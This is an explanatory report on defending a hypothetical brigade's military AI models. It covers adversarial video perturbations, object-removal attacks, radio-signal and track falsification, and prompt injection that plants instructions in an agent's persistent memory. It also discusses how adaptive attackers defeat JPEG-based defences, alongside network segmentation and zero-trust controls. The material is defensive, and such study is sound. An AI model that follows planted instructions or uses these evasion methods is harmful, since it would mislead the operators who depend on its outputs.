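### Video between the camera and the detector

The most relevant video experiment for an army comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) trained YOLOv3, a common type of detector, on daylight and infrared video of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck. They calculated one fixed pattern to lay over every frame so that the detector would find nothing. The pattern could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%.

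An attacker cannot know in advance which vehicle will appear or how far away it will be, so the team tested whether the patterns worked at distances and on vehicles not used to calculate them. They applied one pattern, calculated from vehicles at 1,500 metres, to the other distances between 1,000 and 4,500 metres, and another, calculated from an infantry fighting vehicle and an SUV, to the other seven vehicles. In both tests, the detector's mean average precision, a standard score that reflects both missed and false detections, fell by a median of more than 95%.

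Calculating the pattern required white-box access, but using it requires only access to the camera or its video stream. An attacker could therefore steal or copy the detector and insert the pattern months later. Van Lier and colleagues consider a successful attack of this kind unlikely in a well-protected military system, but severe if it happened. In *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) added such a pattern with a small computer connected between a USB camera and a detector, so an attacker does not necessarily need a network connection.

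A newer attack removes the object from the picture, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) uses 191 frames from cameras at a road junction in South Carolina. The attack program finds each pedestrian with its own detector, searches for an earlier frame in which the same spot was empty, and pastes that piece of background over the person.

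| Detector and frame size | Fall in detections | Attacked frames with no pedestrian detected |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO, 1280 × 720 | 97.59% | 94.48% |
| YOLO, 1920 × 1080 | 91.21% | 88.96% |
| Faster R-CNN, both sizes | about 87% | 71% to 75% |

These figures leave out frames for which the program had no empty background to copy. The researchers used the same detector to find the pedestrians and to score the result, so a brigade with a better detector than the attacker's might still find some of the people. Processing took 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame on a powerful graphics processor, which is too slow to alter every frame of a 30-frame-a-second feed. Because the method depends on a fixed camera, it suits a camera on a mast at the brigade's gate much better than a moving drone, for which the TNO pattern is the greater worry.

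Under the TNO pattern, the tank remains visible, so an officer who watches the clip can see what the detector missed. Hasan's attack leaves no visible trace, and three programs designed to spot edited pictures had little success detecting it. An old recording can also deceive people. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems* (2022) describes a replicating attack on a security camera in which a human operator could not tell the fake video from the original.

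Inserting false objects into a stream can be harder if the receiver controls the camera. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, sent pictures of stop signs over a car's internal network to its driver-assistance software. They then had the receiver randomly vary the width of the camera's picture and check that incoming frames matched. This also distorted the inserted signs. The best attack against this defence had a 0.2% chance of showing a stop sign for 0.2 seconds, while stopping the car takes about 2.5 seconds. A drone's camera might allow a similar check, though someone would have to test how much the changing width impairs the brigade's own detector.

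### Radio signals altered over the air

The invented brigade has no model that works on raw radio signals, but a real brigade might use one to recognise enemy transmitters. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that identifies how a transmitter encodes its data. A small added signal makes it mistake one common encoding, QPSK, for another, 16-QAM.

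The attack is harder than its video counterpart because the attacker has to transmit a signal that adds to the genuine one at the receiver, rather than edit the classifier's input directly. Distance weakens that signal, and terrain and movement can shift it so that it no longer has the intended effect on the classifier. The attacker usually can't query the classifier either, so it has to build a substitute model from transmissions it overhears at its own antenna, where they arrive differently than at the classifier's receiver.

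*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on Wi-Fi fingerprinting, which can recognise a location from the way the surroundings distort a Wi-Fi signal. Perturbations about 18 decibels below the signal, or roughly one sixty-third of its power, succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker would therefore not need to drown out the transmission as a jammer does. The paper mentions the result in a survey of affected fields and does not state there what the attacker knew about the model. The 90% figure is probably best treated as an upper limit for attackers who have to transmit across open country to a receiver they cannot examine.

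### False tracks and shared reports

A track contains few numbers, but an attacker can change each of them a lot. Suppose the fusion model gives equal weight to three accurate reports of a vehicle's position and one false report that places it 2 km away. The false report moves the fused position by 500 metres. With a fourth accurate report, it would move it by 400 metres. The attacker doesn't need gradients or any knowledge of the model beyond a guess at how far off a report can be before the software rejects it.

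Few experiments have tried to mislead real fusion software. *Adversarial machine learning and adversarial risk analysis in multi-source command and control* (Caballero, Friend and Blasch, 2021) described research on manipulating several sources as less developed than work on single algorithms, because defenders must notice an attack across many streams and often several models.

*Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) comes closest. It tested teams of cooperating agents in simple simulations of navigation, pursuit and traffic. Two of the researchers work for Australia's defence science organisation. The attacker in the study has white-box access and alters some of the messages that one agent receives from its teammates. It uses gradients to choose which agent to attack, which messages to alter, and when.

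This attack did more damage than the alternatives in half of the 30 scenarios, by an average of 42% in those. The 42% is relative to the other attacks, not the fall in the team's performance. The more useful finding for the brigade is that the attack generally worked better against agents that shared everything they observed than against agents that had learned what to communicate. A data layer also shares information widely, but its tracks are in a fixed format, and these small simulations differ greatly from fusion software.

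Some attacked teams did better than unattacked ones. Standen and colleagues suggest that they had overestimated how well those agents were trained. The undertrained StarCraft agents raised a similar problem, and in both cases the effect of the attack is hard to separate from the quality of the model.

### Text reports that carry instructions

Prompt injection requires even less technical access, because the attacker only has to get the model to read their text. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes automated tests of this on agents that keep files between tasks, such as standing instructions, a long-term memory and a profile of the user. It generates test cases from 108 combinations of nine risk categories and twelve attack strategies. One group of tests starts with clean files and checks whether outside material can induce the agent to copy a malicious instruction into them.

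The brigade's planner would face this risk if it kept notes between days. A planted sentence in Monday's report on the northern road could enter those notes and influence a plan on Thursday, even if staff had deleted the report by then. Without such notes, the harm would normally end with the plan that used the report. The brigade should decide who can read and clear the notes before it switches on a memory feature.

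Test results from another model are a poor guide to how the brigade's planner would behave, so its staff would have to test the planner itself. Small trials can understate the risk. If 100 planted instructions all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success. Filters may lower the rate, but an attacker with a captured tablet can keep sending reports until somebody cancels its login.

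### Ranking the brigade's models by consequence

The brigade can't use any of these success rates as the probability of an attack in the field. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), researchers have mostly demonstrated such attacks in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was then starting a project, SABER, to find ways to assess military AI. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) reported that no such assessment existed for deployed systems.

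The consequences of a wrong output are easier to estimate, because they depend mostly on the brigade's own procedures. For each wrong output, staff can work out what it would trigger, how soon, and whether a person would catch it first. They should count a human check only if the person has time for it and can see something the attacker has not altered. An officer who has 72 seconds per decision, for example, cannot check the original radar message if finding it takes five minutes.

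| Wrong output | What it triggers | How soon | Would a person catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion model places a real tank 500 metres from its true position | Artillery fire on the wrong place | Minutes | Probably not, since the video shows a real tank |
| Detector labels a civilian truck a tank | A proposed strike on the truck | Minutes | Probably, if an officer watches an unedited clip |
| Detector misses a tank | Nothing, so the tank keeps moving | At once | Probably not, since no alert tells anyone to look |
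| Fusion model shows a tank that does not exist | A drone flight to confirm it | Minutes | Yes, if the drone's video is genuine |
| Planner leaves out the blocked northern road | A column sent towards the obstacle | An hour or more | Perhaps, if someone has read the company's report |

Based on these answers, the fusion model ranks first because its position errors can lead directly to fire on the wrong place, and the video clip the officer usually checks would appear to confirm the target. The detector ranks second because a person can catch its worst error, a false label on a civilian vehicle, but only by watching the clip. The planner ranks third as long as it only drafts options and the staff have time to read them.

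This ranking can change even if the models stay the same. If the brigade strikes with an armed drone instead of artillery, the drone's own camera can correct a position error, and the detector probably becomes the most dangerous of the three. The planner would rank higher if commanders let it dispatch drones by itself. The staff should redo the table whenever they give a model a new permission or cut the time for a decision.

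## Dividing the network into segments

The hypothetical brigade should let as few machines as possible send data to the fusion model, because that model's errors are the most dangerous. Segmentation helps by adding barriers inside the network. The firewall at the edge is not enough on its own, because an attacker with a captured tablet is already behind it.

### Zones and controlled crossings

In 2013 criminals stole login details from a firm that serviced heating and air conditioning for an American retail chain. The chain had let the firm onto its network to monitor temperatures and energy use, and no barrier separated that access from the tills. The criminals put malicious software on the tills and stole the details of about 40 million payment cards. The National Security Agency (NSA), which advises on the security of US military networks, argues in *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout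 the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) that segmentation would probably have protected the payment systems. The brigade's partner resembles the heating firm because it needs access for one purpose, but an intruder could use that access for others.

Engineers usually begin with large zones, an approach called macrosegmentation. They group machines that do similar work, give each group its own range of network addresses, and put firewalls between the groups. Each firewall blocks all traffic by default, and the engineers allow only the exchanges the mission needs. The brigade's zones might look like this.

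| Zone | What it contains | Permitted crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Radar, drone video receiver | Sends tracks and video to the data layer's gateway |
| Partner link | Connection to the partner's headquarters | Sends tracks to the gateway and receives the tracks the brigade has agreed to share |
| Tablets | Soldiers' tablets | Send text reports to the gateway and receive the map |
| Headquarters | Officers' workstations | Read the map and put questions to the planner |
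| Data layer | Gateway and shared store | Exchanges data with the other zones through listed services |
| Models | Detector, fusion model, planner | Read from and write to the data layer, and the planner answers headquarters |
| Management | Engineers' workstations | Reach every zone, but only for named engineers |

Under these rules, someone with a captured tablet can't connect to the radar, the partner or the planner. The management zone needs the strictest protection because an intruder there could reach everything. The machines that train the models belong in a separate zone, which the table leaves out.

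A laptop connected to two zones at once bypasses the firewalls between them, as a memory stick does. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance from the US civilian cybersecurity agency, advises planners to work out how an adversary could bypass a boundary, so that they can at least monitor any route they can't block.

### Rules for each application

Machines within a zone can reach one another freely, so an intruder on the detector's server could move directly to the fusion model. Microsegmentation prevents this by giving each application its own list of permitted connections. The fusion model, for example, could read tracks and detector results from the data layer and write combined tracks back, but could make no other connections. NSA compares macrosegmentation to keeping a company's IT staff out of the accounting department's part of the network, and microsegmentation to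 keeping colleagues in one department out of each other's resources unless their work requires access.

These rules often have to run on the servers themselves, because two applications on the same server can exchange data without passing through a firewall between zones. An old radar may not be able to run the software this requires. For such equipment, CISA suggests enforcing the rules on the network instead, for example with a device in front of the radar that passes only its track messages.

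CISA divides segmentation into four phases. Engineers choose what to segment, find out what it depends on, select the rules, and then test and deploy them. NSA's *Network and Environment Pillar*, part of its current zero trust guidelines for the Pentagon, adds detail to the second phase. Engineers record each application's ports, protocols, and processes, and which servers exchange data.

Testing can begin in a permissive mode, in which the system reports forbidden connections but lets them through. This reveals connections that the engineers missed, but only if somebody uses them during the test. A week of routine activity in barracks won't produce the traffic that appears when one headquarters fails and another takes over, so the brigade should use this mode during an exercise that includes such a failure.

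Some Army units will have to do this work in stages. III Armored Corps is receiving NGC2's transport and computing equipment before its data layer and applications (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). The corps can set up zones now, but it can't write and test rules for each application until the applications arrive.

### Forty applications and one data layer

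If 40 applications, roughly the number in NGC2, can all connect to one another, there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 one-way connections. If each may connect only to the data layer, there are 80, one in each direction per application. At five minutes per connection, an engineer would need 130 hours to review all 1,560 but less than seven hours to review 80.

The difference grows as the Army adds applications. A forty-first application would create 80 new connections in the open design but only two in the restricted one. The Army's October awards to nine application builders, which Ceder puts at $93.6 million, will bring in more applications.

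The restricted design also prevents an intruder who has taken over one application from searching the other 39 for software flaws, because the captured application can connect only to the data layer.

Applications can still influence one another through the records they share. Suppose the brigade has a fuel-planning application with permission to correct vehicle positions. An intruder who controls that application shifts a tank's recorded position by 500 metres. The fusion model reads the altered record, the planner reads the fusion model's result, and the false position appears on the headquarters map. The segmentation rules permit each of these steps.

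If all 40 applications are allowed to both read and write tracks, there are again 1,560 ways for one application to affect another. An intruder can now only change values in a track, but that can be enough to mislead a model. If only three applications can write tracks and all 40 can read them, the number falls to 3 × 39 = 117.

The brigade could take away the fuel planner's permission to change tracks and let it submit corrections as a separate type of record, which the fusion model ignores until someone approves it. The brigade can't take that permission away from the gateway or the fusion model, because both have to write tracks. An intruder who controls either one can still feed false tracks to every model that reads its output.

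### Separate points for deciding and enforcing access

The rules described so far are fixed, so a captured tablet keeps the permissions it had before. Zero trust checks every request, so it can respond to a change like this. It separates the enforcement point, which lets a request through or blocks it, from the decision point, which applies the rules. Here is how CISA's six steps would work if a company commander's tablet asked for the tracks near the northern road.

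1. The tablet sends its request to the enforcement point in front of the data layer.
2. The enforcement point sends the decision point the commander's identity and details of the tablet and its connection.
3. The decision point looks up the rules for reading tracks.
4. It collects any further information that the rules require, such as whether the tablet has its security updates or whether someone has reported it missing.
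5. It records its decision and sends it to the enforcement point.
6. The enforcement point lets the request through or refuses it.

The system can repeat the check while the connection is open. If the commander reports the tablet missing, an engineer changes one entry at the decision point, and every enforcement point that uses it then blocks the tablet. Investigators can also use the records from step 5 to see who requested what.

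This arrangement makes the decision point a valuable target. The NSA gives a similar warning about the central software that configures some segmented networks. An intruder who controlled either might be able to open many crossings at once, so both belong in the management zone.

Until somebody reports a captured tablet missing, false reports the enemy sends from it may still pass every check. A rule that compares the tablet's position with its company's could catch some of these reports, but not if the enemy stays near the company.

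The Pentagon plans to bring zero trust to the IT on all its unclassified and secret networks before the end of fiscal 2027, according to Resnick's *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (2025). NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) sorts the plan's 152 activities into five phases. Equipment that controls physical processes must reach the basic level by the end of fiscal 2030 and the advanced level by the end of fiscal 2033. When DefenseScoop reported those dates in December 2025, officials were still working on deadlines for weapon systems.

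*Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that, a year later, defence leaders are still trying to secure legacy hardware. The brigade's servers could therefore meet their deadline well before its radar and guns do. Until then, any old equipment that feeds the models will need a barrier in front of it.

### The NGC2 memo of September 2025

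An early NGC2 prototype lacked several of these controls. In an internal memo signed on 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, called for the Army to treat it as "very high risk". *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' U.S. army memo*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes the main findings.

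In an early NGC2 prototype, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. The system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted third-party applications whose security the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Chiulli warned that an adversary could gain "persistent undetectable access". Pomerleau, in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, also quotes Chiulli's complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

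Each of these weaknesses made the others worse. A flaw in one application could have let an intruder in, the open permissions would have given them access to everything else, and without logs investigators would have struggled to reconstruct what happened. The danger to the models would have depended on whether users could change records as well as read them.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the assessment was part of a process for finding and mitigating vulnerabilities. According to *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025), the Army dealt with the problems immediately. Anduril called the findings "an outdated snapshot" and said it had addressed them in the normal course of development. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform".

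Palantir's reply is compatible with Chiulli's findings, because a platform with flawless code can still give every user access to everything if nobody has set up the permissions.

It is less clear what the Army had fixed, and when. Dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2 control* cites Army officials as saying that their measures allowed an exercise to go ahead without delay on 15 September, ten days after the memo. Ten days might be enough to define user roles and switch on logging, but reviewing more than 600 possible vulnerabilities in three applications would mean over 60 a day. The news aggregator Particle.news reports Garciga as saying that most problems took days or weeks to resolve and that one application still needed work, which seems more plausible than an immediate fix for everything.

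The evidence from 2026 is strongest on outside software. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control modernisation, told Axios that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment. Security teams also keep scanning applications in use. The automatic quarantine of one application suggests that the Army now monitors how applications behave. Army officials gave Axios less detail about permissions, such as whether a logistics clerk can still open targeting data.

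The Army also wants to add software quickly. At a press briefing two months after the memo, transcribed in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), Welch said the Army could bring a new application into its approved environment in days, when the process would normally take nearly a year. Faster approval also gets security fixes to soldiers sooner, but it gives reviewers less time to find flaws. Narrow permissions would limit the damage from any flaw they miss.

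### Data diodes and cross-domain guards

A firewall can let through traffic it should block if an engineer mistypes a rule or an intruder exploits a flaw. A data diode prevents this in one direction because its hardware can carry data only one way. A common design is an optical fibre with a light source at the sending end and a light detector at the receiving end, which has nothing that can send light back.

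The receiver therefore can't confirm that a message has arrived. Most network software relies on these confirmations, so the diode needs a program on each side to manage the one-way transfer. The sender can transmit extra copies in case some are lost. If the link randomly loses one message in 100, sending everything twice cuts the loss to about one in 10,000 but doubles the traffic.

Which way the diode points decides what it protects.

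| Direction | What it prevents on that link | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Into the system only | Sending plans or a model's answers out, and controlling malicious software inside through a two-way connection | False tracks, altered video, planted instructions and malicious files coming in |
| Out of the system only | Any input from outside, true or false | Disclosure of whatever the system sends out |

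Suppose the brigade receives its partner's tracks through a data diode that only lets data in. An intruder at the partner's headquarters can't use that link to read the brigade's plans or see how the fusion model responds, but can still add a nonexistent tank to the brigade's map. Reversing the diode would block false tracks, but it would also block the partner's real ones, even if there were 30 of them for every false one.

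An outward diode is better suited to data that the brigade only needs to send, such as copies of its logs for a distant monitoring centre. An intruder at the centre could read the logs but could not use the link to attack the brigade.

Installing two diodes in opposite directions restores two-way exchange, along with the risks of both directions. The brigade then needs to check what passes through, and between networks of different classification a cross-domain guard does this. A guard ends the connection on one side and starts a separate one on the other, so programs on the two networks never communicate directly. It could, for example, remove a field that identifies a secret sensor before releasing a track to the partner. The Pentagon's policy for these crossings is DoWI 8540.01, listed by its chief information officer, the DoW CIO. A guard can inspect and sometimes rebuild incoming data,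 but a correctly formatted track that reports a tank that doesn't exist may still get through.

### What segmentation costs in battle

An access check might take a few milliseconds if the decision point is on a server at the brigade's headquarters. If the decision point is at a distant base, and the request and reply both travel through a satellite in geostationary orbit, the signal alone takes about half a second. Six such checks between the radar and the headquarters map would add about three seconds, in which a vehicle moving at 60 km/h travels about 50 metres. The brigade should therefore keep a decision point close to its forces. The new NGC2 equipment makes this possible, since according to Lawrence it includes servers for processing data in forward positions.

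A lost connection can do more harm than a slow one. In the July 2026 exercise at Fort Irwin, equipment had semi-frequent connectivity problems, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Some soldiers cooled overheated antennas with T-shirts soaked in ice water. Axios reported that others temporarily lost access to parts of the platform, and some kept whiteboard maps as backups while they learned to use their tablets.

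The brigade has to decide in advance what an enforcement point does when it can't reach the decision point. If it refuses every request, an enemy who jams the link also shuts down the applications behind it. If it accepts every request, jamming removes the barrier. As a compromise, the enforcement point can reuse recent decisions for a limited time. With a 12-hour limit, a captured tablet could keep working for up to 12 hours at a cut-off post. A one-hour limit reduces that risk but locks out any soldier at the post whose last approved request was more than an hour ago. Short limits are probably better for permission to write tracks, and longer ones for permission to read the map.

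Cutting off a suspected intruder can also hurt the defender. DefenseScoop quotes a warning that responding to an attack by shutting down a sensor, or the controls for water and power, amounts to "a denial of service on yourself". Small zones limit this harm because the brigade can disconnect one tablet or application without losing a whole feed.

Sharing data with allies requires many more access rules. With five partners and ten types of record, the brigade must make 50 decisions about read access and 50 about write access. NSA illustrates automated segmentation with a fictional research project in which an employee of a partner organisation downloads ransomware and the system isolates the infected machine within seconds. In battle, the same automatic response could remove all of a partner's tracks from the map, perhaps because of a false alarm. The brigade might prefer to keep displaying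 those tracks with a warning while an officer phones the partner.

Segmentation is hardest to reconcile with the purpose of NGC2. At the 2025 briefing, Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tests the platform, said the key to it was "a unified data layer". If the data are in one place, Ellis said, "anybody can use that wherever they are on the battlefield". Taken literally, that is close to the open access that Chiulli had criticised two months earlier.

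However, users of a single store can have different permissions. NSA's guidelines call for labels on data, and for filters that use those labels to control what each application can request. The brigade could keep all its tracks in one data layer and still let only users with clearance see the tracks that came from a secret sensor. The labels have to be right, though, because a wrong one could hide a real tank from the company facing it.

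Write permissions matter more than read permissions for protecting the models. An extra user with read access can leak a track or study how a model behaves, but falsifying the model's input requires write access. The brigade can therefore achieve much of Ellis's aim by letting many cleared users read the shared picture while allowing only a few applications to change it.

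## Writing firewall rules and inspecting content

Even with tight write permissions, the gateway has to accept tracks, video and text from machines that an enemy might control, so the brigade also needs rules about the messages themselves. What those rules can stop depends on how much of each message the firewall reads.

### What each kind of firewall reads

When a radar sends a track report over a network, software wraps the report in a layer of port numbers, which identify the program at each end, and then a layer of network addresses, which identify the machines. NIST's *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* compares firewalls by which layers they can examine. The guide dates from 2009 and does not bind national security systems, but engineers still use its main categories.

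A packet filter checks each packet's addresses, port numbers, protocol and direction of travel. It judges each packet separately and ignores the contents. Many packet filters can't tell when a sender has forged the source address.

A stateful firewall also keeps a table of open connections. It drops any packet marked as part of a connection that isn't in the table, so an attacker can't get a packet in just by labelling it as a reply. This works less well for UDP, a protocol that live video often uses, because UDP doesn't formally open or close connections. The firewall can only match a packet's addresses and ports to an entry in the table, and delete that entry after a set time.

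An application-layer firewall inspects the contents of messages, a technique vendors often call deep packet inspection. It can, for example, reject a username of 1,000 characters, or let users download files from a server but not upload them. To check tracks, it must be able to parse the track format. Ready-made checks exist for web, email and database traffic, but the brigade's supplier would probably have to write the checks for a military format. NIST warns that many products deviate slightly from the standards they implement, so a firewall that enforces a standard exactly might reject the partner's real tracks.

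A proxy also reads the message and, like a cross-domain guard, keeps the sender's connection separate from the receiver's. Reading everything takes time, so some proxies are too slow for live video. Each type of message needs its own proxy program. Vendors offer generic proxies for unfamiliar formats, but these let traffic through with little inspection, which removes most of the benefit of using a proxy.

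### Where to decrypt

If the radar encrypts its reports all the way to the data layer, a firewall along the route can inspect little more than the addresses, sizes and timing of the packets. It can't distinguish a track from a malicious file unless something decrypts the traffic first.

The edge firewall can inspect the reports if the encrypted link ends there, but they then cross the brigade's internal network unencrypted unless the firewall encrypts them again. A proxy deeper in the network can decrypt, inspect and re-encrypt them. The receiving server can also inspect messages itself after decrypting them. This keeps them encrypted for the whole journey, but a harmful message reaches the server before anything has checked it, and an intruder with administrator rights on that server can switch the checks off.

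A proxy just in front of the gateway is probably the best choice for tracks and text reports, which are short. It would hold the keys to several feeds, so it needs protection as strict as the management zone's. NIST describes gateways that pass traffic they can't decrypt through to the application. The brigade should block and record such traffic instead, even though it will lose some genuine reports from radios with expired keys.

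### Four messages and six rules

Suppose the proxy has decrypted the traffic and the firewall in front of the gateway applies these rules. The firewall starts at the top and uses the first rule whose sender, destination and port match the message's. If the message fails that rule's content check, the firewall blocks it.

| Rule | Sender | Destination | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any outside machine using an address that belongs inside the brigade | Anywhere | Block |
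| 2 | Drone video receiver | Gateway, video port | Pass if the frame decodes properly and measures 1280 by 720 pixels |
| 3 | Radar | Gateway, track port | Pass if every field has the right type, length and range |
| 4 | Partner's track server | Gateway, track port | Pass if every field has the right type, length and range |
| 5 | Soldiers' tablets | Gateway, report port | Pass if the message is plain text of up to 2,000 characters |
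| 6 | Anyone | Anywhere | Block and record |

Rule 6 makes this a deny-by-default list. The video rule is near the top because video accounts for most of the packets, and the firewall works faster if it finds a match early.

In a port scan, an intruder on an office computer in the partner's headquarters tries 1,000 ports on the gateway to see which ones answer. Rule 1 doesn't apply because the computer uses its own, outside address. Rules 2 to 5 don't apply because it isn't one of the listed senders. Rule 6 blocks and records all 1,000 attempts. If the intruder controlled the partner's track server instead, rule 6 would block 999 attempts, and the intruder would learn only the port that accepts tracks, which is already in the server's settings.

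**A malformed track.** A track report arrives from the radar's address with 4,000 characters in the identifier field, which should hold 12. Attackers have long used oversized fields to crash programs or take control of them. The report matches the sender, destination and port in Rule 3, but its identifier fails the length check, so the firewall blocks it. A packet filter that checks only addresses and ports would have let it through.

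Suppose an intruder who controls the partner's track server changes a tank's latitude from 35.300 to 35.318 degrees, which shifts its reported position by about 2 km. The altered track still matches rule 4 and passes, because the new latitude is a number of the right length between −90 and 90 and the other fields are unchanged. The engineers could narrow the permitted range to the brigade's own area, but if that area is 50 km across, a position that is wrong by 2 km will usually still fall inside it.

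**A perturbed video frame.** An intruder on the drone video receiver adds a pattern that changes each pixel's brightness by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The TNO tests used the same 8-step limit. A value of 120 might become 128, which is just as valid. The frame decodes and has the right dimensions, so rule 2 lets it through. The firewall has no copy of the original frame to compare it with.

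The firewall blocks the first two messages because a rule can describe what is wrong with them without any knowledge of the battlefield. A checker could reject the false track only if it had other evidence about where the tank is, and the altered frame only if it could tell the calculated pattern from ordinary camera noise.

The order of the rules also matters. Suppose an engineer fixes a fault during an exercise by adding "pass everything from the partner's network" above rule 4. Rule 4 stays on the list but no longer has any effect, so the malformed track would get through if the partner's server sent it. NIST recommends reviewing or testing rules periodically, and repeating an outer firewall's relevant rules on the inner ones in case somebody later loosens the outer firewall.

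### Guards that rebuild files

A cross-domain guard can go further than a firewall by copying the permitted parts of an incoming file into a new one and discarding the original. For a picture, it decodes the file into pixels and writes a new file from them. This removes any malicious code hidden in the original's header, even code previously unknown to virus scanners. For a document, it can keep the text and drop the macros, which are small programs embedded in the file.

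Rebuilding does not remove false content, so the guard would copy the false latitude of 35.318 into a new track message and a planted instruction into a new text file. Rebuilding also invalidates any digital signature on the original, so the guard has to check that signature beforehand and then add its own.

Pictures are a partial exception. If the guard saves them in a compressed format such as JPEG, it changes the pixels slightly, which may disturb a perturbation.

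### Does re-encoding remove a perturbation?

JPEG describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. If the step is 20, JPEG stores a strength of 43 as 40. A perturbation that raises the strength to 47 disappears, because 47 also rounds to 40. But an attacker who knows the step can raise the strength to 51, which rounds to 60, so JPEG turns a change of 8 into a change of 20.

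*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) describes early work in which JPEG compression made models more robust, even at a fairly high quality setting of 75. In 2017, Shin and Song replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation. This let an attacker calculate gradients through the compression and the model together, and produce perturbations that still fooled the model after compression.

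In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared JPEG with newer compressors that are neural networks. They used ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and let the attacker change each pixel by at most 4/255. The attacker always had access to the classifier. In the "unaware" column of the table below, the attacker did not know that images were compressed before classification. For the "aware" column, the researchers tried several attacks designed for each compressor and kept the most effective.

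| Compressor | Accuracy without an attack | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior (learned) | 78.7% | 48.8% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC (learned, realistic) | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% |
| CRDR (learned, realistic setting) | 61.7% | 59.8% | 34.5% |
| MRIC (learned, realistic setting) | 63.1% | 59.3% | 39.0% |

JPEG compression works well against an attacker who doesn't know about it, reducing accuracy by less than five points, but it is nearly useless against one who does. A brigade that relies on it therefore depends on the enemy not learning how its guard works, which a single captured manual could reveal.

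Hyperprior's result is a warning that a defense can do well in a vendor's tests because the attack was weak. When the researchers attacked it in the standard way, by calculating gradients through the compressor, accuracy stayed at about 79% and the defense looked almost perfect. But replacing those gradients with random noise made little difference, so they had not been guiding the attack usefully. The researchers then trained a second network to imitate the compressor, and an attack using that network's gradients cut accuracy to 1%.

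The realistic compressors did better. They fill in detail that compression removed, such as the texture of leaves, so the result looks like a natural photograph. Räber and colleagues argue that this makes an attack harder rather than just hiding the gradients. However, most of these figures come from attacks of only ten steps. With 400 steps, CRDR's accuracy fell to 19.2%. Compression also consistently reduced the accuracy of the 11 classifiers the team tested that were already trained or designed to resist attacks, so a brigade can't assume that adding compression to such a classifier will help.

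A realistic compressor can invent detail, such as leaves that were never there. This could mislead an officer who needs to know whether a smudge under a tree is a gun barrel. If the brigade used such a compressor, it would be safer to show the officer the original picture and give the rebuilt one only to the detector.

Other experiments differ on how much of an attack's success an informed attacker can recover. *DRIFT* (2026) attacked camera-guided robot control models and measured the share of normally successful tasks that the attack made fail. JPEG compression at quality 50 cut this share to 2%, and an attacker who allowed for the compression raised it to only 28.7%. At quality 75 or higher, the original attack still made 75% to 100% of tasks fail in two of the groups. In *Latent Danger Zone* (2025), by contrast, a black-box attack on a classifier of small images still succeeded 65% of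 the time after JPEG compression.

It also matters whether compression happens before or after the attack. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) altered pictures from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and cut a classifier's accuracy from 79% to 23%. Compressing the altered pictures raised accuracy to 46%. Accuracy fell to 8% when they altered pictures that JPEG had already compressed, which suggests that compression can make a later attack more damaging. The gap between 23% and 8% may exaggerate this effect. In the paper's results by perturbation size, attacking compressed pictures lowers accuracy by only about one to four points more than attacking uncompressed ones with the same method.

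A drone normally compresses its video before transmission, so an attacker on the link would alter compressed frames, which a guard would then compress again. None of these experiments tested that exact sequence on military video. The brigade should at least place the guard after the last point an attacker is likely to reach, because re-encoding at the edge does not protect against an intruder who alters frames in the data layer.

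Re-encoding is still worth having because it removes hidden code and makes the enemy's task harder, but speed limits the choice of method. CRDR took 1.5 seconds to process 100 test pictures, while a defence using a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, took more than an hour. The brigade would also need to measure how compression affects real targets, because a tank 4 km away may cover only a few pixels, and compression strong enough to remove a perturbation might also erase the tank.

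### AI firewalls for prompts and outputs

Vendors sell products called AI firewalls, or guardrails, that screen the text going into a language model and the answers coming out. Some use lists of forbidden phrases. Many use a second model to estimate how likely a text is to contain a prompt injection, and block the text if the estimate is above a chosen threshold. An output filter might stop the planner from revealing the location of a secret sensor.

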